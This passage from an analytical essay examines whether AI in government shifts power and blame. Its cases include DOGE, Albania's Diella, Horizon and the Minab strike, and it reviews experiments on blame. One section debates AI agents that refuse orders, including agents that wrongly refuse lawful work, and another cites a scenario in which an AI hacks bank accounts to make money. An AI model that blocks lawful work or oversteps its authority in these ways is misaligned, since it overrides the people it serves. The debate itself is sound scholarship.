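| Which review bodies dropped out | The panels, lawyers and auditors consulted on the last ten changes in each period | A body may still exist but receive the papers after the decision |
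| How staffing changed | Posts by task, with departures and dismissals | Cuts may have removed routine work that involved no judgement |

The signs need to be read together. The invented benefits office would show a large change on the first sign, but power reached the minister only if the official who lowered the threshold was following the minister's instructions and could not safely refuse. A useful summary is the number of people who could each have stopped the change by refusing. If that number fell from twelve to two, and the minister appoints and can dismiss both, power has moved to the top.

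### US federal agencies in 2025 and 2026

American agencies use more AI than they used to. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, counted 32 uses of generative AI at eleven agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Rozenshtein cites this growth, but it came before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and it does not show who controls the systems. A tool that summarises documents counts the same as one that picks grants to cancel. Rozenshtein also cites the $800 million in AI contracts that the Defense Department awarded in July 2025, but they don't show who controls the systems either.

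There is less evidence about who can change the rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI systems that seriously affect people before using them, and to keep humans overseeing them. It also let each agency's chief AI officer waive these requirements for a particular system, with a written justification and a report to the budget office. Because one official can remove a system's main safeguards, an auditor should begin with the list of waivers. In the case of the cancelled humanities grants, two outsiders from DOGE set the criterion, and the acting head's objection changed nothing.

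DOGE also used AI on the civil service. Rozenshtein reports that it used Llama 2, a model anyone can download and run, to classify replies to a January 2025 email that offered federal employees a way to resign. A later email asked staff to describe their week's accomplishments, and he says DOGE used AI to judge whether their work was essential. He points out that similar software could look for dissent or disloyalty, but sorting replies is not evidence that anyone used it that way. To show that someone did, an inquiry would need the prompts and a record of what happened to the people the software flagged.

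The clearest changes were to review bodies and staffing. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the officials. By November, according to the director of the Office of Personnel Management, about 317,000 employees had left the government that year and 68,000 had joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce outside the postal service. In February 2026 the same office issued a rule that makes it easier to dismiss staff in posts that influence policy. It estimated that the rule would affect about 50,000 posts.

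Together these figures support the charge that power moved towards the president. Most of it moved by old methods, such as dismissals, resignations and executive orders, and software was used where a few people needed to get through many cases quickly. Rozenshtein's theory centres on a federal model that applies the president's preferences across agencies, but nobody has yet documented one. The loss of staff could also reduce the president's power, because an agency with too few people may fail to carry out even the orders it wants to follow.

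### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new government would include Diella, a chatbot the state had launched in January to help users of its online portal. He promised that competitions for government contracts would be "100% incorruptible".

The legal documents gave Diella much less. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the Presidency said that Article 2 of its decree assigned a function to the prime minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes the article as making Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The president approved a cabinet of sixteen members that did not include Diella. DW adds that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member to be a natural person.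 CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that the president did not call the role a ministerial post and that the leader of the main opposition group in parliament considered it unconstitutional.

The decree names Rama as the person responsible, which makes it hard for him to blame the software. He has also played down the software's authority, saying "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. But Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* reports that he spoke of handing all procurement over to AI, with people taking no part in most of the work. He promised that auditors would be able to trace every step.

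On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing. According to the government's summary, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that technology will support every stage while people make the decisions. In the speech itself he said that Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The work done at these stages can determine who wins. For example, a specification can rule out every supplier but one before anybody opens a bid, which leaves the official who signs the award with no choice to make.

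None of this was in operation yet. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new system, and the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In February 2026 an IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. So there is no public example yet of Rama passing off a decision as Diella's, or of Diella keeping a tender honest.

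Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the agency that built and oversees Diella, which Tirana Times describes as an office under the prime minister's authority. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that in December 2025 they carried out a large operation with the National Bureau of Investigation and took measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. In August 2026 police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a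 central figure, according to Tirana Times (2026).

Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle money. The evidence doesn't establish this. When IntelliNews reported in August 2026, prosecutors had charged several people but indicted nobody, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, claimed more modestly to DW that Diella distracted the opposition from debating the government's programme and legitimacy. This fits the parliamentary session of 18 September 2025, when Rama played a video of the avatar, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

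The purchasing reform matters more than the avatar for judging whether power moved to the top of government. The Centralised Purchasing Operator is taking over tenders that ministries used to run. According to SCAN TV's *Rama*, the prime minister wants other agencies and local governments to join, though he acknowledged that he cannot force the local ones. This would give fewer people control over public contracts even if the government never used AI. Whether it also moves power to the top depends on who appoints the operator's managers and who can change the criteria for judging bids.

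One sensible reason for the reform is that specialised buyers should be harder to cheat than officials who run one large tender a year. Rama also reports that the share of procedures without open competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder in 2025, against 32.3% in the European Union. But this progress came before any AI took part, and a rigged tender in which two friendly companies bid against each other would not show up in these figures. A criminal group that once had to corrupt people in several ministries might also now need to corrupt only one office.

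### The case for an obedient state

An elected leader may reasonably want a government that carries out the programme people voted for. Civil servants are not elected, and an official who delays a lawful reform out of dislike for it frustrates the voters as well as the minister. Officials can also use their discretion unfairly, as when Dutch grant officials awarded girls less money on the grounds that girls could sew. O'Keefe and his co-authors concede that helping a president carry out his agenda has significant benefits, and some of them would like AI to have a large role in government.

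The constitutional version of this argument relies on the US Supreme Court's claim that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation. Rozenshtein reasons that if this makes the president the proper overseer of every official, software that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would be the height of democratic accountability. He considers that conclusion absurd and a reason to reconsider the theory, and he asks whether bureaucratic friction might be "a feature, not a bug".

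His conclusion is too broad if it protects every kind of friction. A legislature is also elected, and a leader's programme becomes binding largely through the laws it passes. Leaders therefore have a good claim to obedience when they carry out those laws, but a poor one when they try to get around them. Staff who slow down a lawful order and staff who refuse an unlawful one both create friction, but only the second group is protecting what voters decided through their representatives. Software built to remove the first kind of resistance will usually remove the second as well.

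### Power draining to whoever runs the system

Rozenshtein assumes that the power civil servants lose goes to the president. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that this power tends to go to whoever controls the flow of information and the drafting of decisions, while the ruler keeps only the formal right to decide.

The argument draws on imperial China, where the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself. He could not read everything from the provinces, so the court came to rely on secretaries, who attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject the proposal and write his own reply, but that took far more effort than approving it, so the secretaries' drafts in effect became the decisions. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers gained similar power by choosing which reports reached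 the emperor first.

Niu sees the same positions in modern software. Many AI systems search a collection of documents and pass only the few best matches to the model, which writes a summary or a draft. A minister who reads the draft doesn't see the documents that the search left out. Checking the draft means redoing the work that the system was meant to save. Models trained on human ratings may also learn to write what the minister wants to hear.

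One of Rozenshtein's scenarios supports Niu's view. A foreign system probes the American power grid at 3:47 a.m., a military AI disrupts the attacker's networks within three minutes, and the president learns about it at breakfast. The executive branch has gained power over Congress, but the president has lost power to the people who wrote the rules of engagement into the software. The model that supplies presidential opinions has the same weakness, since whoever trains it decides which views it presents as the president's on issues such as wetlands.

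Niu also tests a related idea on ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. As more of a country's public services went online, the AI Incident Database, which collects published reports of AI failures, became less likely to record any failure there the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. The estimate is imprecise, and the version with the firmer statistical result covers only six countries. Niu acknowledges that a lack of recorded failures could mean fewer failures as easily as hidden ones. The test also measures publicity, and power can move from a ruler to a secretariat without any press coverage.

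The better evidence comes from particular cases, though not always in the way Niu describes them. The Robodebt inquiries found that officials shielded the Cabinet from the effects of the policy by deleting the word "averaging" from a draft that ministers later approved, whereas Niu attributes the shielding to the software. The finding supports the claim about people who draft documents but provides little evidence about algorithms. If the Albanian allegations are true, officials who ran the state's digital systems were serving a criminal group while the prime minister had formal authority over their agency, which also fits Niu's theory. But someone above them may have known, and the published allegations do not settle this.

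### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Developers and their customers choose to make AI agents obedient, and they could choose differently. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI agents in government could automatically comply with court orders, report abuses to Congress or send its committees live updates on their work. Such an agent could be a more reliable check than an official who fears losing a pension.

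They pose these as research questions, and the obstacles are serious. Rozenshtein notes that nobody has yet worked out how to train a model to follow the law, or what that would mean when lawyers disagree. An agent would probably have to rely on the government's own legal advice, which can be wrong. In the Robodebt case, a lawyer under pressure wrote a mistaken opinion, and an agent that trusted it would have kept sending demands. Every copy of an agent would also make the same mistake at once, whereas one person in an office of a thousand might notice something the others had missed.

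An agent's refusal also has to stop the order, because a refusal that officials can get around only delays them. But if they can't get around it, whoever wrote the agent's limits has a veto over an elected government. That might be the legislature, which would be easy to defend, or a private company, which would be another case of power passing to the system's operators.

### What evidence would decide

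The dispute between Rozenshtein and Niu is partly testable. An auditor could take 200 cases the system handled and ask the minister to decide them from the original files, without seeing the system's results. Disagreement in four cases would mean the system is carrying out her wishes closely, while disagreement in sixty would mean somebody else's judgement has governed almost a third of the decisions made in her name. She should decide some of the files twice, a few weeks apart, because people are not always consistent. Rozenshtein suggests that a president would check samples in this way to keep the model accurate, so a government that built such a model would already have much of the evidence.

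The log of changes would help explain any gap. Niu proposes that systems record which documents they found and left out, and why they excluded each one. If results shifted soon after the minister gave an instruction, power probably lies with her. If they shifted after an engineer adjusted the search settings, and the minister learned of it months later or never, power probably lies below her.

AI agents should be tested on whether they refuse unlawful orders and carry out lawful ones. Lawyers could write a hundred realistic orders, half of them unlawful, and give them to the agents and to experienced civil servants. The orders would have to be new, since a model may have been trained on the rulings on old ones. An agent that refused 45 of the unlawful orders and 20 of the lawful ones would stop most illegal acts but also obstruct the government's lawful work. The testers should then let officials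 try to get around each refusal and count how often they succeed.

Evidence can show what kinds of orders civil servants have resisted, though it can't settle how much obedience an elected leader deserves. Researchers could collect orders that civil servants delayed or refused over the past twenty years and check how many a court or auditor later found unlawful. If most were unlawful, making it harder for staff to resist would be dangerous, but if most were lawful reforms that staff disliked, the case for a more obedient state would be stronger.

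## Tracing responsibility through firms and suppliers

The engineer who adjusts a system's settings may not work for the government. Public bodies buy much of their software, and the seller has often built it on another firm's product. Suppose one firm trains a risk model, a second builds it into a product for managing claims, and a benefits office licenses that product. A woman with a valid claim then loses six weeks of benefits. The firm that trained the model may truthfully say that it never saw her claim, the seller that it delivered what the office ordered, and the office that it relied on specialists.

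Bovens's "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a decision, is worse here because those people work for separate organisations, which have trade secrets to protect and lawyers who advise them to admit nothing. A minister can order a civil servant to explain a system's threshold, but she can demand from a supplier only what the contract entitles her to. An investigator should therefore read the contract before interviewing anyone. Some officials may not mind having such limited access, since survey evidence suggests that citizens blame an agency less for a system it bought from a supplier.

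### What to look for in a contract

Who sets the thresholds is usually recorded in the specification, the list of settings, or the procedure for changes, and rarely in the main agreement. Many products come with a default threshold. The supplier proposed that number, but an office that never changed it still chose to use it. It also matters whether the supplier can install a new version without the customer's consent. Firms that provide language models regularly retire old ones, and if an office's prompt then goes to the replacement, its decisions may change even though nobody in government decided to change them.

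The right to inspect covers testing the system, seeing its logs and letting an outsider do both. It should extend to the firm that trained the model, because the seller may be unable to explain how it works. A customer that has to pay for each correction, as Houston's school district would have had to, will probably request few.

An investigator needs the warranties and any limit on the supplier's liability to find out who pays for errors. When the official lowered the threshold, 5,700 people with valid claims lost payments. If the office later gives each of them £100 in compensation, on top of the money it already owed them, the compensation costs £570,000. Suppose the supplier is liable only where the software departs from its specification, and only up to one year's fee of £300,000. The software met its specification, so the supplier owes nothing. If a programming fault had flagged the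 same people, the supplier would have paid £300,000 and the taxpayer £270,000.

A limit on a supplier's liability shows who had a financial reason to look for mistakes. It is not suspicious in itself, since a small firm could not insure against every possible loss. If the government office paid no compensation either, the whole cost would fall on the claimants, who could not inspect anything.

A contract divides the cost between the parties who signed it, but it doesn't determine whom the claimant can hold responsible, because the claimant didn't sign it.

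### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after their grandmother died. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that the chatbot on the airline's website suggested customers could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed the $880 fare difference at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

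The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In its February 2024 decision, the tribunal said this in effect suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It replied that the chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site (quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman, 2024). Because "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's phrase, accounts that say the airline claimed its chatbot was a legal person go too far. The airline's actual argument was little better, since firms are generally liable for what their employees tell customers.

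According to Mondaq, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The sum is small and the decision does not bind any court, but the case is useful because Moffatt did not have to prove who had designed or programmed the chatbot. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that there was apparently no evidence on this. Moffatt needed to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so had cost money.

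An inquiry can therefore decide who answers to the public before it traces the suppliers. If a supplier was at fault, the airline could try to recover the money under their contract without making the customer wait.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The state-owned British Post Office runs many of its branches through self-employed operators called subpostmasters. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch should have held more cash than it did, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Faults in Horizon had caused many of these shortfalls.

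Southern Riverina News puts the number of convictions at about 1,000. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, of which 50 to 60 did not end in conviction. On either account, courts convicted more than 900 people.

The operators' contract made them liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. The Post Office treated almost any unexplained shortfall as such a loss, which in practice left operators to prove that the computer was wrong. Courts in England and Wales made this harder because they presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors who relied on computer records used to have to show that the computer had been working. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, while the Post Office was installing Horizon, and the repeal took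 effect in 2000.

The presumption exists for a sensible reason, since without it a defendant could make prosecutors prove that every phone record and till receipt was sound. But it assumes that the defendant can find evidence of a fault if there is one. A subpostmaster saw only a shortfall on a screen. BTW Media points out that Fujitsu did not prosecute the operators but controlled important technical evidence on which the prosecutions depended. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, had no lawyer when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. He lost in 2007, and legal costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that he is now suing both the Post Office and Fujitsu for millions of pounds.

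In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2024, after a television drama about the case caused public outrage, Parliament passed a law to clear sub-postmasters convicted over such shortfalls. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

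The public inquiry into the Post Office Horizon scandal, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025. The inquiry's summary, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), describes people who had to pay for small losses and others who went to prison. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened, and that at least 59 had contemplated suicide, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Jones (2025), in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*, quotes his finding that a number of Post Office employees, senior and not so senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original version of Horizon could make errors, but maintained the fiction that its data was accurate.

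That finding leaves open which of them were deceitful and which were only negligent. Williams may settle this for individuals in the remaining five volumes, which he was still completing in July 2026. BTW Media reports that the people he criticises were being given a chance to respond before publication. It also reports government figures showing that about £1.6 billion in compensation had been paid by June 2026.

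Fujitsu's share is also unsettled. In a statement on the first volume, Fujitsu (2025) repeated its apology for its role in the subpostmasters' suffering and said it was talking with the government about contributing to the compensation. Police are also investigating.

Like the Three Mile Island plant workers Elish describes, the Horizon operators had the least control over the system but took the blame for its failures. When someone claims that computer records prove a person was at fault, an investigator should ask who holds the log of the computer's errors and whether the accused has seen it.

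### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts exceed 170. The school was once inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. According to Air Force Times, satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

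American forces were choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. The system uses several AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude. Palantir, the Pentagon and Anthropic have made statements about different aspects of AI.

The Pentagon has described AI's role in the campaign but not in this strike. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster. That same month, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a "thorough probe" of the school strike. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

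NDTV reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, called platforms like Maven "instrumental" to the American conduct of the war but insisted that responsibility for using their output lay with the military. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), he said the principle was that "a human makes the final decision" and that he thought it had been obeyed. The article rightly points out that he cannot know this without knowing how the model was used. Amnesty International accused him of shifting blame to the military. But the military did control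 the strikes, and saying so would be responsibility laundering only if it hid a relevant choice by Anthropic, and no published evidence shows that it did.

Accounts from unnamed officials fill part of the gap. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed the people who compile target lists. They thought the compound had probably been on a list prepared in advance, and that analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to record them. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a legitimate target, a label left over from when it was part of the base. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that CNN's sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck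 old intelligence.

Bloomberg's account of the unpublished investigation gives AI a larger role. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, says the account describes a series of failures, including the outdated label, shortened timetables and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

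These accounts can all be true. If the database listed the school as a military building, Maven could have recommended it without any fault in the software, and an analyst in a hurry could have trusted the recommendation. A better tool might have caught the mistake, since the school had its own website. But nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether the recommendation changed anything, because the school might have been attacked anyway based on the old list. The published accounts also don't establish what Claude did in this case. Albergotti describes Claude as summarising documents for Maven, while The Next Web describes a system that uses Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets.

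Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, an investigator would need to know what that person could see and how long they had to decide. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. That average is not the time each review took, because many people worked at once and had prepared some targets earlier.

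The history of the school's entry in the database, Maven's log for that target and the names of those who approved the target would establish what part AI played. If only the Pentagon has the logs, neither the suppliers nor their accusers can show whether either product was at fault. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, but that finding does not establish what part the software played.

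### Job cuts attributed to AI

Executives who cut jobs sometimes cite AI as the reason without being asked. They have a motive, because investors may prefer a company that is becoming more efficient to one that hired too many people or is losing customers. Critics call this AI washing. Even when the explanation is true, managers remain responsible for the cuts, because if software does a tenth of a team's work, they can still choose whether to shrink the team or produce more.

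The most quoted figures on job cuts blamed on AI come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. In 2025 employers attributed 54,836 of 1,206,374 cuts to AI, or 4.5%. In the first quarter of 2026 they attributed 27,645 of 217,362, or about 13%. This method measures how often employers blame AI, but it cannot show whether AI caused the cuts.

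Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan came closer to the real cause of job cuts in a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives, reported in *Harvard Business Review*. In it, 21% said their organisations had made large cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, while only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use. A manager who cuts jobs on a forecast need not be lying, but the forecast is the manager's own judgement, and the AI has not yet replaced anybody.

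Other surveys also found few job cuts caused by AI so far. In a 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, about 1% of service firms in its region reported laying off workers because of AI in the previous six months. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. Both surveys rely on managers' answers, and managers may not know, or may not want to admit, why a job disappeared.

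Employers' statements on New York State's form for announcing mass layoffs have legal weight, and since March 2025 the form has asked whether automation was a reason. Press reports in early 2026 found that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed the form, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box for automation. Companies may interpret the question narrowly, so this doesn't prove that AI played no part. But if a company credits AI for layoffs on a call with investors and leaves the box empty for the same layoffs, an investigator can ask it to explain the difference.

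There is also evidence that layoff figures understate AI's effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Employers can cause such a fall by hiring fewer beginners, which layoff figures don't record. All of this evidence predates the models of late 2026, which can do much more of an employee's work, so AI may now be the real cause of job losses more often.

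The best way to start checking a company's claim that AI replaced its workers is to compare dates. The system should have been in use before the cuts, and the company should have a list of the tasks it took over and some measure of how well it did them. A company that can produce only a plan to buy a system cut the jobs for some other reason, or on a guess that AI could do the work. Later job advertisements are also worth checking, because an employer that soon hires people for the same tasks, perhaps through a contractor or in a country with lower wages, still needed people to do the work.

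## Testing whether the public accepts the excuse

An executive who attributes job cuts to AI hopes investors will believe it, and a minister who tells parliament that the system selected the claims hopes voters will believe her. The charge of responsibility laundering assumes that such explanations can shift blame. If voters blame the minister anyway, they remain a check on her power.

Researchers usually test this by describing a harmful decision to people, varying who or what made it, and asking whom they blame, but their results conflict.

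### Mistakes by public officials

The clearest evidence that the public accepts the excuse comes from China. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, gave 1,098 citizens invented accounts of an administrative error. People blamed the authorities less when AI had made the error or helped make it than when a human decision-maker had. They blamed the authorities more when the account included information about how deserving the victims were. A department might therefore reduce the blame it receives by using AI and by keeping information about the victims from the public.

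Dutch citizens were less forgiving. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) asked 2,483 people about discrimination by a public body, committed by either an algorithm or a person. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Respondents held the public body just as responsible for the algorithm's discrimination as for the person's, but more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had. Automating a decision would not have protected a Dutch minister, but buying the software might have helped a little. Respondents may have reasoned that an organisation has less control over a product it buys, which is often true of the code but seldom of the decision threshold.

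Legal scholars fear that judges will use risk scores to avoid blame, and American researchers tested this in two experiments. In the scenario, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both have recommended probation or prison. If the scholars are right, people should blame the judge less for following the algorithm and more for ignoring it.

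Neither happened. In the first experiment, with 2,765 people, blame was 9 points higher on a 100-point scale when the judge had followed the algorithm than when the judge had decided alone, and about 6 points higher when the judge had ignored a recommendation of prison. The source of the advice made no reliable difference. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. Respondents blamed the algorithm too, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. Many felt that a judge who follows an algorithm has failed to use their own judgement, and one wrote that judges "hold the office".

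### Punishment that costs money

Survey respondents give up nothing when they assign blame, but in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people had to give up their own points to punish someone. Participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some had first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by a person, that recommended one of the options. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every one spent.

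Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who had kept everything without receiving any advice. When the person had been advised to be selfish, evaluators spent 4.33 points if AI had written the advice and 4.35 if a human had. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from AI or a human. Selfish people who had ignored advice to share were punished more than those who had received no advice. Evaluators rated selfish people as more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but did not punish them more.

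The same pattern appears in *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It* (2022), which covers courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. People held a biased decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed to the decision, and a human adviser reduced responsibility by about as much. This suggests that blaming software deflects about as much responsibility as blaming a committee or a consultant.

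When someone delegates the whole task instead of taking advice, the results are also mixed. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites two experiments. In one, by Feier and colleagues, people punished the delegator less for a bad outcome if the delegate was a machine rather than a person. In the other, by Gogoll and Uhl, observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) also counts against the excuse. People judged an unfair division of money even less acceptable when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a human did.

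### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure blame. Suppose a respondent rates the minister's blame at 70 out of 100 and the software's, on a separate scale, at 40. If the survey instead asks her to divide 100 points between the two in the same proportion, the minister gets about 64. If the software were not listed, the minister would get all 100. She blames the minister just as much in each case, but a survey that makes people divide the blame will show the minister's share falling when the software is listed.

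The judge experiments used separate ratings and found no such reduction. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which people had to divide up the blame. The researcher sometimes gave the AI a name, an age and hobbies, and people who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind tended to assign less blame to the company. An election is closer to the separate ratings, because a voter who is angry at the software can still vote against the minister. The experiment suggests caution about announcing a virtual minister with a face and a name, as Albania did, but it isn't evidence that Albanian voters have been fooled.

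The person's role matters too. People expect a judge to think independently, while someone playing a game for points has no duty to reject advice. Ministers are more like judges in this respect, so the judge experiments are probably the better guide to how voters would treat ministers.

The kind of wrong also differs between experiments. People usually see prejudice when a manager discriminates, but less readily when a program does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports that people were also less likely to find a company legally liable when it discriminated through an algorithm. This only partly conflicts with the Dutch result, since people can be less angry with an organisation and still hold it accountable. The Dutch respondents were also judging public bodies, in a country whose cabinet had fallen over a benefits scandal involving an algorithm.

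The Chinese respondents' greater leniency is harder to explain. They may be wary of telling a survey that the authorities are at fault, but that would reduce blame for human errors too, so it can't explain the gap by itself. They may also trust the technology more, or think that officials control it less. Only running the same experiment in several countries could separate these explanations.

People also seem to consider how much the machine did on its own. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. Everyone read the same story, so the ratings do not show whether a more precise instruction would have increased the user's blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human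 teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI system were jointly responsible as a team, observers held the person more responsible. These findings are compatible if people blame a machine mainly for what it chose. In the invented benefits office, the official's threshold settled every case, so the software chose nothing. A minister who told a language model to find savings and let it choose the method might avoid more of the blame than that official.

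For elected or appointed officials in democracies, there is stronger evidence that the excuse fails than that it works. The Dutch and American judge experiments, which together involved about 6,700 people, found that using an algorithm did not protect officials from blame, except for some advantage when the algorithm was bought. The evidence that the excuse works is stronger for companies and in China.

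### Blame that lands on the victim

Software is not a legal person, so a court cannot hold it at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when the law rules out blaming it. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a voice cloned from the victim's TikTok videos. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the firm that deployed the system and the AI. They then divided it again after being told that the AI could not bear any fault.

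In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault. In the second, those points had to be reassigned, and much of the AI's share did not go to the firm. Some of it moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted. For example, a juror might first give the firm 60 points, the victim 10 and the AI 30. Sharing out the AI's points in proportion would leave the victim with about 14. If the victim ends up with 20, it is debatable whether to count the whole 10-point increase as a shift or only the 6 points above the proportional share.

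Where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, each of those points costs the victim money. A firm that blames the AI could therefore gain even if the court rejects the argument. The experiment can't show how much it would gain, because every juror first saw a list that included the AI, so we don't know how they would have divided the fault without it. But the result fits what happened to Michigan's claimants, whose failure to answer a questionnaire counted as fraud.

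### Whether people delegate as if it works

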